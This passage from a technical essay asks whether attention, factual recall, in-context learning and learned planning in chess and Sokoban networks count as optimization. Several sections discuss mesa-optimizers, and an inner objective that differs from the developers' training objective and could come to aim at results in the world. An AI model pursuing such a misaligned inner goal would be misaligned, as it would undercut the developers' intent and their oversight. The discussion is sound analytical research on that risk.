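where the $x_i$ are the stored patterns and $\beta$ controls how sharply the network distinguishes between them. Each update replaces $q$ with a weighted average of the patterns:

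$$q_{\text{new}} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w = \text{softmax}(\beta\, x_i \cdot q)$$

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) shows that this update is transformer attention, with the state as the query and the patterns as the keys. In attention, $\beta$ is 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The network then multiplies the result of the update by one more matrix to get the output.

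Replacing the first term with a straight-line approximation at the current $q$ shows why the update lowers the energy. The approximate energy is never below the true energy, and the two are equal at the current $q$. The approximation is lowest at the weighted average above, so moving there can't raise the true energy. The formula gives this point directly, so the network doesn't have to search for it.

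In a small example, a network stores the numbers 1 and −1 and starts from 0.5. With $\beta$ set to 2, the state moves to 0.76, then 0.91, then 0.95, and settles near 0.96, close to the stored 1. With $\beta$ set to 1, it moves to 0.46, then 0.43, and drifts toward 0, halfway between the two memories. Energy falls at every step in both cases, even though the network retrieves neither number when $\beta$ is 1.

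The match with attention is also limited. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) notes that each update equals the computation in an attention layer with a single head and identity projections, which leave the vectors unchanged before the layer compares and averages them. Real transformers have many heads and learned projections, and they perform one update per layer before the next layer computes new keys. According to *Energy Transformer* (2023), a modern Hopfield network can apply its update repeatedly only if its keys stay constant. The paper therefore introduces a different kind of attention, with an extra term that makes one energy fall as the whole system runs. So we can describe an attention step in an ordinary transformer as lowering an energy, but that doesn't mean the transformer lowers any single energy from its first layer to its last.

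### Recalling a fact

Attention can only move information between positions, so when a prompt asks for the capital of France without mentioning Paris, the answer has to come from the model's weights. Multi-layer perceptrons are a natural place to store it. Each of their units responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector to the output. In principle, a unit or group of units could respond to "France" together with "capital" and add a vector that makes "Paris" more likely. This would work much like attention, except that training would have fixed the keys and values.

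Agarwal found that the type of fact takes effect at the final position well before the particular country does. This result doesn't require the model to list all the capitals and then pick one. The vector for "capital" could combine with the vector for "France" when it arrives, and together they could trigger the answer. The route from Dallas to Texas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues traced looks like two such steps in a row. When they replaced Texas with California, the model's answer switched to "Sacramento". This isn't evidence that the model was maximizing anything, because they changed what the model was looking up, not the standard it used to judge answers.

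The code that picks the next token may compare "Paris" with every other token and keep the most probable one, but by then the network has already retrieved the fact.

### Nearest-neighbour lookup

Many AI applications also store documents or notes outside the model. A separate network turns each note into an embedding, a vector that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the program embeds it too and retrieves the closest note:

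$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; \text{sim}(q, x_i)$$

Here $\text{sim}$ measures similarity. This retrieval is direct optimization, because the program scores the stored notes against the question and keeps the best. Large databases often use an index to skip most of the notes, which saves time but can miss the closest one.

If the three items that scored 2, 1 and 0 contain the numbers 10, 20 and 60, nearest-neighbour lookup returns 10, whereas attention returns about 17, which isn't stored in any of them. The two methods give nearly the same result if the scores are far enough apart. When all three scores are ten times as large, attention puts more than 99.99% of the weight on the first item and returns almost exactly 10.

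A nearest-neighbour program optimizes only for similarity. If someone asks when the office closes, last year's note about closing times may be the closest match even though the hours have since changed. If a developer changes the measure of similarity to favour recent notes, the program will return a newer one without retraining.

### Deciding what to look up

An AI agent could instead keep track of which notes help it succeed. *When to Forget* (2026) proposes a running score for each memory, which estimates the probability that a task succeeds when the agent has retrieved that memory:

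$$p^+(m) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid m \text{ retrieved}]$$

In a small experiment with 3,000 episodes and embedding-based retrieval, an outdated memory's score fell below a threshold of 0.40 by episode 300 and ended at 0.17. A specialist memory's score settled at 0.77.

This score tracks what the agent's owner wants much more closely than similarity does, but it can still mislead. The proof that it converges to the right value doesn't cover cases where the decision to retrieve a memory is correlated with the outcome. Suppose a note raises the agent's success rate on hard tasks from 20% to 35%, and the agent retrieves it only for those tasks. Its score will be 0.35, below the threshold, even though it helps. A useless note that the agent retrieves only for easy tasks might score 0.90.

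People also have to decide whether to keep trying to remember something. *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall* (Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) separates this decision from recall itself. In its model, progress toward a memory builds up at a rate that depends on the memory's strength, and recall happens when that progress reaches a threshold. Only a second process, which monitors the progress, compares the expected benefit of continuing with the expected time and effort, and it ends the search when the benefit is too small to justify them.

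The model predicts that people will recall strong memories faster than weak ones, but will take longer to give up on strong memories they fail to recall. To test this, Callaway and colleagues showed people 40 pictures, each paired with a word, and tested them twice on every pair to measure how well they knew it. In a final round, participants earned three cents for a correct word, lost one cent for a wrong one, and got a bonus for speed even if they skipped. The results from 506 people matched both predictions. However, Callaway and colleagues don't claim that people carry out the model's calculations.

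A more direct test is to change the payoffs. In *A Rational Analysis of Memory Search Termination*, Davelaar, Yu and colleagues asked 43 people to recall lists of words and press a key when they wanted to stop. At first, people earned 100 points for each correct word and lost 100 for each second. For one group, the reward then fell to 50 and the penalty rose to 150, and these people stopped sooner, as the researchers had predicted. For the other group, the reward rose to 150 and the penalty fell to 50, and these people should have searched for longer but didn't. The researchers suggest that people adjust when they are losing points but see no reason to change a strategy that works. The number of words people recalled didn't change significantly in either group.

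The four questions therefore separate recall from the decisions around it:

| Process | Does it compare candidates? | Does it represent the standard inside? | Does the output follow when the standard changes? | Is the standard about the world or about accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network | No: each unit reacts to its inputs | Only implicitly, in the connections | Yes, but only because changing the connections changes the mechanism too | Accuracy |
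| Attention | It scores every item but averages them instead of choosing one | No: it has scores, but doesn't calculate the total they maximize | No | Accuracy |
| Factual recall in a language model | Not as far as the evidence shows | No sign of one so far | Probably only after retraining | Accuracy |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | Yes, and it keeps the closest | Yes, as a measure of similarity | Yes | Accuracy |
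| Deciding what to look up, or when to stop | Yes, if it weighs looking against stopping | Often, as an estimate of success or payoff | In a program that calculates payoffs, yes; in people, only partly | Either |

The last row also matters for accuracy, because a goal can influence what someone believes by directing what they look up. A lawyer who wants to win may search only for cases that support the client. The cases may all be genuine, but anyone who reads only them will get a distorted picture of the law.

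## In-context learning

In-context learning is the ability to improve at a task from examples in the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) introduces it with an example from GPT-3. Given a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 makes "Polish" the most probable next word. The prompt contains no instruction to name nationalities, and the model's weights don't change.

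Researchers disagree more about how in-context learning works than about how recall or deduction works. Some think the model runs an optimization algorithm every time it reads a prompt. Others think it works out which task the examples come from, copies from earlier in the prompt, or blends strategies it learned in training. For example, a prompt might pair the input 1 with the output 2 and the input 2 with the output 4, and the model has to predict the output for 3. Most people would say 6, but simple versions of these accounts give 3, 5, 4 and 7.5.

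### Gradient descent in the forward pass

Gradient descent is the step-by-step method of lowering a loss that developers use to train networks. Suppose we use it to fit a line $y = wx$ to the two examples, with half the sum of the squared errors as the loss:

$$L(w) = \tfrac12(w\cdot 1-2)^2 + \tfrac12(w\cdot 2-4)^2$$

The slope of this loss is $(w-2)\cdot 1 + (2w-4)\cdot 2$. If $w$ starts at 0, the slope is −2 − 8 = −10, so a gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 moves $w$ to 1. The prediction for an input of 3 is then 1 × 3 = 3.

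An attention layer can reach the same number without calculating $w$. In linear attention, a simplified version with no softmax, the layer multiplies each key by the query and uses the results directly as weights on the values. If the keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are the outputs 2 and 4, and the query is 3, then the weights are 3 and 6 and the total is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 3 again. For a query $x$ and any set of examples, one step of size $\eta$ from $w=0$ gives

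$$\Big(\eta\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\,x \;=\; \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

The left side is gradient descent, which turns the examples into a new weight and then applies it to the query. The right side is attention, which compares the query with each example and then adds up the results. Both sides multiply the same terms in a different order.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, constructed attention weights that do this in any number of dimensions. They average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, which only rescales the step. They then trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with 10 points in 10 dimensions. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights approximately matched the constructed ones, and a layer with weights halfway between the two performed just as well.

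The trained layer also failed the way gradient descent does. In our example, a step of 0.2 would give the right answer, 6. But on the points (2,4) and (4,8), which lie on the same line, the same step moves $w$ to 8 and gives a prediction of 24. When von Oswald and colleagues used larger inputs than in training, the layer's errors grew along with those of gradient descent.

Several layers can take several steps. In our example, a second step of 0.1 takes the prediction from 3 to 4.5, and a third takes it to 5.25. The deeper networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than plain gradient descent, but a variant that also corrects for the curvature of the loss matched them closely. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies such training theoretically. According to Ott's summary in *Context Collapse* (2025), the best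 linear transformer with one layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which adjusts the step to the way inputs typically vary.

All this assumes that each input arrives in the same token as its output, whereas text puts them in separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the first layer of a two-layer network learned to combine neighbouring tokens during training, after which the network's accuracy jumped to that of one step of gradient descent. They called their trained transformers "mesa-optimizers", Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. They also proposed that language models learn in context in a similar way, though they expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process.

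### Does it happen in language models?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that these results show what a transformer can do but don't establish what language models actually do. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks only on regression problems laid out as examples followed by a query, whereas language models learn from ordinary text, which rarely has that format.

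The constructed weights also differ from those of real models. With vectors as long as those of LLaMa-7B, an early open model from Meta, the construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero. Shen and colleagues found far fewer entries close to zero in the actual model. The construction also hard-codes the number of examples and fails when there are none.

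Shen and colleagues also argue that in-context learning is more sensitive than gradient descent to the order of examples. A gradient step adds up the errors, so shuffling the examples makes no difference. When the researchers gave LLaMa-7B eight labelled news stories in 10 different orders, its probabilities varied much more than when they fine-tuned it on the same stories. The probabilities also varied more than with versions of gradient descent that are sensitive to order.

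Fine-tuning also produced different answers from prompting. When Shen and colleagues compared the 10 most probable next tokens, they found less overlap between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one than between two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning needed far more data too. Its accuracy on the news stories was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512, comparable to prompting with only a few examples.

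These comparisons are strong evidence against the claim that prompting a language model is equivalent to fine-tuning it. They are weaker evidence against the idea that some small part of the network fits a simple model to the examples, because Shen and colleagues tried updating single matrices in a middle and a deep layer but couldn't test every possible part. Gradient descent may not fully explain even networks trained on regression. Shen and colleagues point out that Akyürek and colleagues found gradient descent only in small networks, while larger ones behaved like ordinary least squares, which computes the best-fitting line directly and would give 6.

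If a model runs gradient descent, its internal predictions should approach the answer in steps, such as 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and should overshoot when the inputs are unusually large. A method that solves for the line directly would show neither pattern.

### Bayesian inference over tasks

Xie and colleagues proposed instead that the model infers which task the examples come from. During pre-training, a network predicts text better if it can tell what kind of document it is reading, such as a biography or a recipe. It can use the same skill on a prompt. If $c$ stands for the hidden task or "concept", the probability of an output is

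$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose the probability that a prompt is a list of nationalities starts at 2%, and each example is 10 times as likely if the prompt is such a list as if it isn't. One example raises the probability to 17%, two to 67%, and three to 95%. The examples select a concept the model learned in training rather than teaching it what nationalities are.

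Xie and colleagues proved that this works when pre-training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple text generators that move between unseen states and produce a token from each. The main difficulty is that prompts look strange as documents, since biographies seldom go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". The predictions still become optimal as examples accumulate, if the right concept differs enough from the others for the evidence to outweigh this strangeness. They also trained networks on a small artificial dataset of this kind. In-context learning appeared in both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, so it doesn't seem to require a transformer's attention layers.

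But, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, the theorem does not say that a model treats any natural-language prompt this way. The title of Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, promises more. Their proof splits a predictor's expected squared error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}$$

The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the best possible predictor. The Bayes gap is how far the model falls short of that predictor.

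In our example, suppose slopes vary across tasks with mean 0 and variance 1, and the output noise also has variance 1. The best estimate of $w$ is then 10/(5 + 1), or 1.67, and the best prediction is 5, which is below 6 because slopes near zero are more likely under the prior. The posterior variance of the prediction is 1.5, so a model that predicts 3 has an expected error of 1.5 + (5 − 3)² = 5.5.

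This split holds for every predictor, good or bad, so it isn't evidence about mechanism. The proof's substantive results are that the gap shrinks as training includes more and longer prompts, and that uncertainty about the type of task disappears exponentially fast as examples accumulate. The proof covers only transformers with uniform attention, which average all the examples equally and therefore can't be sensitive to their order, although real language models are.

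One prompt may not be enough to distinguish Bayesian inference from gradient descent. A single descent step of size 1/6 also predicts 5 for our two examples. But if we remove the second example, the Bayesian prediction is 3 and the descent step gives 1. Bayesian inference gives more weight to each example when there are few of them, whereas a fixed step size gives each example the same weight however many there are.

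### Tests on language models

A Bayesian reasoner can't learn anything on average from imagined data. Suppose someone with no initial view of a coin's bias sees two heads in three flips, and so gives the next flip a 60% chance of heads. If they imagine heads, their probability of heads on the following flip rises to 67%, and if they imagine tails, it falls to 50%. The average is 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 50%, which is still 60%. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

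In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this question on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models continued simple random sequences, with each generated value added to the prompt. In some settings their predictions drifted, especially over long continuations, and their uncertainty didn't shrink as Bayes' rule requires. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They give the example of a company that uses a model to fill in data for missing patients in a drug trial. The company could get a different result depending on which patient's data it fills in first.

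Later tests measured how large these departures are. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models start with biased expectations about coins but broadly follow Bayes' rule as flips accumulate, so most of their errors come from bad priors. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, gave two Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 random symbols and compared their next predictions with the exact Bayesian answer. On sequences of 0s and 1s, the 7-billion-parameter model fell short by an average of 0.020 bits and the 14-billion-parameter model by 0.011. These gaps are small compared with the 1 bit of uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The models were still sensitive to the order of the symbols, which an exact Bayesian reasoner would ignore here.

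After 256 symbols, though, simple counting would do almost as well as Bayes' rule. If 192 of them are 1s, counting gives the next symbol a 75.0% chance of being 1, and Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives 74.8%. But after a single 1, counting gives 100% and Bayes' rule gives 67%. Chlon and colleagues found that the models' predictions were closer to Bayes' rule than to counting, by the widest margin on short prompts. This result is better evidence of Bayesian prediction than the small losses on long prompts.

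Drift may also be temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in context. Its average probabilities changed over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

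Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) show in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that quite different posteriors can lead to the same average prediction, so even perfect predictions wouldn't settle what a model "believes" about the task. To recover the posterior, they let the model continue a sequence many times and treat the share of 1s in each long continuation as a sample. They trained a transformer on sequences with a uniform prior over the chance of a 1, then prompted it with five 1s and 27 zeros. The samples closely followed the exact posterior. The method uses only generated text, so it can recover the posterior implied by a model's behaviour but doesn't show how the network computes it. The network needn't maximize anything to do this, just as someone applying Bayes' rule directly needn't.

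### Copying

Induction heads, a much simpler mechanism, explain part of in-context learning. An induction head is an attention component that looks up an earlier occurrence of the current token in the prompt and copies whatever followed it. In "dax 7, wug 4, dax", it finds the first "dax" and predicts "7". This usually takes two layers. A component in an earlier layer records at each position which token came before, so the position of "7" is marked as following "dax". The induction head then matches the current "dax" to that record and copies the "7".

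A strict copier can't answer our query, because 3 hasn't appeared before. One that accepts near matches would treat 3 as closest to 2 and answer 4. We can therefore recognize copying by its errors, since the answer always comes from the prompt. Copying should also work equally well with meaningless labels, whereas a model that recognizes a familiar task should do worse when nonsense words replace "German" and "Indian".

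Copying doesn't explain "Polish", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Other attention components, called function-vector heads, carry a compact vector that represents the task, such as giving a person's nationality. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in several language models and found that larger models depend mainly on function-vector heads to learn from a few examples. Induction heads may be a precursor that appears earlier in training. A task vector fits well with the idea that examples select a known task, but it doesn't require the model to weigh tasks by exact probabilities.

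One model can also use several mechanisms at once. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 2.42 million parameters on interrupted sequences. Each sequence had its own random rule for turning one list of five numbers into the next, and a label marked where the sequence stopped and resumed. The labels changed from one prompt to the next, so the network couldn't memorize what they meant.

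When a sequence resumes, the network can identify it only by looking up its label. After one more list of numbers, it can identify the sequence from the numbers alone. Daniels and colleagues found both methods, in separate circuits, though they had expected only one. The network learned to continue a resumed sequence well before it learned to restart one from its label. They saw a similar gap on a translation task in checkpoints saved during the training of the language model OLMo, which could continue an answer before it could reliably begin one.

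### Memorizing and generalizing

The algorithm a network uses can also change during training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies small transformers trained on three kinds of problem: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, regression, and classifying items. For each kind, the training tasks were a fixed set drawn from a wider range. The paper compares each network with two ideal Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the training tasks, while the generalizing predictor's prior covers the whole range.

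Suppose the only slopes in training were −1 and 2.5. Given our two examples, a memorizing predictor assigns nearly all its probability to a slope of 2.5 and outputs 7.5. Its output stays at 7.5 however many points on the line $y=2x$ we add. The generalizing predictor outputs 5 at first, and its output moves toward 6 as we add points.

Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network often generalized at first and switched to memorizing later in training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorizing gives lower loss on the training tasks, but it is more complex, and its complexity grows with the number of tasks. A network therefore starts by generalizing and switches only once there is enough evidence that the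 lower loss outweighs the added complexity.

They turned this into a formula that blends the two predictors, with three parameters fitted to the networks' behaviour. The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs throughout training, including in conditions they hadn't used to fit it. Aswadi and colleagues later found both patterns, the effect of more tasks and the late switch to memorizing, by sampling from networks' posteriors instead of comparing predictions.

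The explanation is a rational analysis, like Anderson's of human memory, so the network need not calculate the trade-off. It also helps explain why experiments disagree, since researchers who train the same network on different numbers of tasks, or for different lengths of time, can find different algorithms. To check for memorizing, an experimenter can test a network on slopes between those it saw in training. If the network runs simple gradient descent, its estimates should not be pulled toward the training slopes, because it retains only a step size from them. But it is unclear how to run this test on a language model, because nobody has listed the vast number of tasks in its training text.

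### An equivalent change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, return to the idea that a prompt acts like training. They prove that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is exactly the same as that of a particular change to the weights of its multi-layer perceptron. Let $a$ be the output of attention at the query without the examples, $a+\delta$ the output with them, and $W$ the weights that come next. The smallest change that has the same effect is

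$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

For instance, let $W$ be (1, 1) and let the examples change the attention output from (1, 2) to (3, 2). The next layer then receives 3 + 2 = 5, instead of the 3 it would receive without the examples. Here $W\delta$ is 2, so $\Delta W$ is 2 × (1, 2)/5, or (0.4, 0.8). The new weights (1.4, 1.8) applied to the old output (1, 2) give 1.4 + 3.6 = 5.

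Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never calculates this change. They also show that the sequence of equivalent weights follows a form of gradient descent as a prompt gets longer. But they acknowledge that this form comes from algebra. Any sequence of changes to $W$ counts as gradient descent on some loss if we choose the loss to suit each change. Shah's recipe for utility functions relies on the same freedom.

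The result is more informative when the loss is set independently. For linear attention with suitable weights, Dherin and colleagues recover an ordinary descent step on the squared error, which gives 3 for our prompt. In regression experiments, they also found that the implied changes closely tracked those from fine-tuning.

The general theorem holds whether a network copies, memorizes or applies Bayes' rule, so no test could distinguish it from the other accounts. It would be more useful to test whether the same weight change works for different queries. Fine-tuning gives a model one new set of weights that it uses for every query, whereas $\Delta W$ usually depends on the query. If one fixed change could replace the examples for every query, it would be more reasonable to say that the model had learned something from them.

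### Fitting examples is a limited goal

If a model's forward pass runs gradient descent on its prompt, it searches through possible values of $w$, guided by a loss that depends on the examples. That makes it an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, since gradient descent is their main example of the optimizer that trains a network. A strict reader could object that a single layer uses the slope of the loss without calculating the loss itself, and never compares two values of $w$. This objection is weaker for a deep network in which each layer improves on the previous layer's value of $w$.

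But the objective is only to fit the examples in the prompt. If we change the outputs to −2 and −4, the same procedure predicts −3, whether or not the new outputs are true. If the outputs were a patient's temperature on successive days, the search would reduce the error of a line through the readings, but it would not lower the fever. It also can't change the readings to make them easier to fit, because they are already in the prompt when the forward pass begins. The next prompt starts the process again from the same initial weight.

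This inner objective can conflict with the training objective, which is to predict the query correctly. A perfect fit to our examples gives an answer of 6. If the outputs are as noisy as we assumed earlier, 6 has an expected error of 2.5, while the best answer, 5, has an expected error of 1.5. Stopping after three small steps gives 5.25, which is better than running the search to the end. This is the sort of mismatch Hubinger and colleagues worry about, between a trained system's objective and the one its developers trained it on. It makes the predictions less accurate but doesn't give the system a goal involving anything outside the prompt.

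### Learning from rewards in the prompt

In-context reinforcement learning could change this. The prompt contains a record of actions and the rewards that followed, and the model's choices improve as the record grows, even though its weights don't change. Developers can encourage this improvement by training a model with reinforcement learning on many tasks while letting it see its earlier attempts at the current one. Another method, algorithm distillation, trains a transformer to predict the actions in long records of other agents learning by trial and error.

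Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The first is known to pay out 60% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a good button that pays out 90% of the time or a bad one that pays out 20% of the time. The second button's average is 55%, so an agent with one press left should choose the first. An agent with 100 presses left should try the second. If a few presses are enough to tell which kind it is, the agent can keep pressing it if it is good and switch to the first if it is bad, and so expect to win on nearly 75% of its remaining presses.

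A system that only fits its examples can estimate both payout rates, but it has no reason to press the new button. Pressing it to learn something useful for later makes sense only for a system whose choices serve a further result in the world. An inner optimizer of this kind would be much closer to the ones Hubinger and colleagues worry about.

| Process | Does it compare candidates? | Does it represent the standard inside? | Does the output follow when the standard changes? | Is the standard about the world or about accuracy? |
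|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the prompt | Loosely: it improves one estimate step by step | Partly: it uses the slope of the loss | It follows new examples, but not a switch to a different measure of error | Accuracy |
| Bayesian inference over tasks | No: it weighs tasks but keeps them all | No | No | Accuracy |
| Copying | It scores earlier tokens for a match | No | No | Accuracy |
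| Blend of memorizing and generalizing | No | No | Only after retraining | Accuracy |
| In-context reinforcement learning | Yes, if it weighs actions by their expected reward | Possibly, as an estimate of reward | Yes, if it is pursuing the reward in the prompt | The world |

Exploration alone doesn't show whether a model is optimizing or only predicting. A transformer trained by algorithm distillation may press a new button because the agents in its training records usually did that next, in which case it is still predicting. The same doubt applies to a language model that runs a command, reads the error message and tries a different command. It may be working toward a program that runs, or continuing a kind of text in which people keep trying.

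One way to test this is to tell the model halfway through that each payout now subtracts a point from its score. A model that had only learned to repeat whatever was followed by a payout would keep doing so, while one that chose actions for their effect on the score would switch to the button that produces payouts least often. Even the second model's objective would have come from the prompt, and would normally disappear with it unless the model could save notes for its next session.

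## Planning, and how optimizers are built from parts that do not optimize

An agent that presses an unfamiliar button because the result will help it later is planning in a small way. Planning means working out what different actions would lead to before taking one. The word "optimizing" describes planning better than it describes anything else AI systems do when they think. The clearest example is the tree search in a chess program.

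### Searching two moves ahead

Suppose a chess program is playing White with material equal, and it is choosing between capturing a pawn with its queen and making a knight move that captures nothing. To evaluate a position, it adds up White's pieces, counting 1 for a pawn and 9 for a queen, and subtracts Black's total. If it looked only one move ahead, it would capture the pawn, because that scores 1 and the knight move scores 0.

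Looking two moves ahead, the program also lists Black's replies. Every reply to the knight move leaves the score at 0. Most replies to the pawn capture leave it at 1, but one of them takes the queen, which makes it −8. The program assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so the capture is worth −8 and the program moves the knight. In symbols, it chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_b E(a,b)$$

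where $a$ is White's move, $b$ is Black's reply and $E$ is the evaluation of the position that results. To look further ahead, the program keeps alternating between White's best move and Black's.

With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 900 positions to evaluate after two moves and 810,000 after four. Programs save time by skipping branches that can't affect the choice. Once this program has calculated that the knight move is worth 0 and that one reply to the capture leads to −8, it can skip the other replies to the capture.

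Modern engines also use neural networks to guide the search, as AlphaGo did. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how this works in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. Its network gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game. The search visits a move more often if it has a high probability or leads to positions with a good predicted result, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. Training then adjusts the network's probabilities to match each move's share of the visits. If a search made 600 of its 800 visits to one move, the network's target for that move is 75%. Through this process, called amortized optimization, the network learns to produce in one forward pass roughly what the search took hundreds of passes to find.

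### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela's network is strong even without the search. It may recognize promising moves from the look of the board, or it may have learned to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this on 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

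The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. The researchers made a small change to the board, ran the network on the changed board, and copied the vector for one square into the original run. In layer 10, copying the vector for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the odds of the correct move by enough, on average, to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, would have lowered it only to about 37%. A simple probe could also read the third move's destination from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

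Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play or only follows one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked at 609 puzzles where the network was split about evenly between two good moves. Interfering with the square where one of them lands made the network more likely to choose the other. Interfering with the next move in the same line often had this effect too, which suggests that the network compares the two lines. Cruz also found faint traces of moves up to seven ahead, but cautions that all this could be sophisticated pattern matching.

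Sandmann and colleagues found that the network doesn't always play the solution it has computed. They read off the move it would choose if it stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the winning move but the final output didn't. Most of these solutions involved giving up a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. When the researchers altered the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them.

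The researchers also showed the network the positions after the winning move and after the move it had chosen. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it gave the winning move the better chance of victory. A program that compared the two moves using those predictions would almost always have picked the right one. Leela's search does make such comparisons, and in these puzzles it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. So the network by itself looks ahead, but it doesn't reliably choose the move that leads to the position it rates highest.

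### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in search procedure or model of the game. The paper counts a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

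Their probes could predict from the network's activity which way it would later push a box off each square. Together these directions traced routes from boxes to targets. The researchers then tried to change the network's plans in 200 levels where the player could take a short route or a long one. They added a vector representing "never step here" to squares on the short route, and another that directed the player along the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors. In similar levels, changing the route of a box worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random vectors.

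The plans also improved when the researchers gave the network more time to compute by making it wait five steps before moving. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, and consists mostly of examples in which it seems to drop a blocked route and form a longer one.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. Some groups of units, which they call path channels, store instructions such as "push right from this square". Small filters extend these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a path runs into a wall, a negative value appears there, and the same filters carry it back along the path, erasing the last few steps so another path can form. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

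Wiping the stored information from the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to get a network trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level, by making the filters 1.4 times as strong.

This network compares candidates by the strength of pieces of path, whereas a chess program calculates a score for each complete line of moves and keeps the best. The filters that continue a path straight ahead are also stronger than those that turn it, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

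### How much search fits in one pass

Language models can plan ahead as well. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found representations of "rabbit" and "habit" in the model before it had written any of the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". The model therefore represented an ending in advance and chose the earlier words to reach it. It also had two candidates available, but the experiment doesn't show whether it scored them against each other.

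A forward pass seems to have more room for search than some alignment researchers had expected. They expected little because it has a fixed number of layers and can't loop or branch, but successive layers can act as successive steps, and each layer can extend several paths at once. Leela's network looks ahead within 15 layers, and Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with no recurrent loop.

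But the researchers were right that a single pass has limits. Leela's network runs the same 15 layers on every position, while a tree search can run for an hour on a difficult one. The main Sokoban networks partly get around this limit by carrying their plans over from one step to the next. A language model can do something similar by writing its plans down.

### Written reasoning and rewards for results

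Suppose a user asks how to get to a meeting, and a model writes that the train takes four hours and the flight takes five including time at the airport, so the train is better. The model has compared the two options by travel time. If the user asks for the cheapest route instead, it can compare prices. This is optimization only if the comparison determines the answer, rather than justifying a choice the model had already made.

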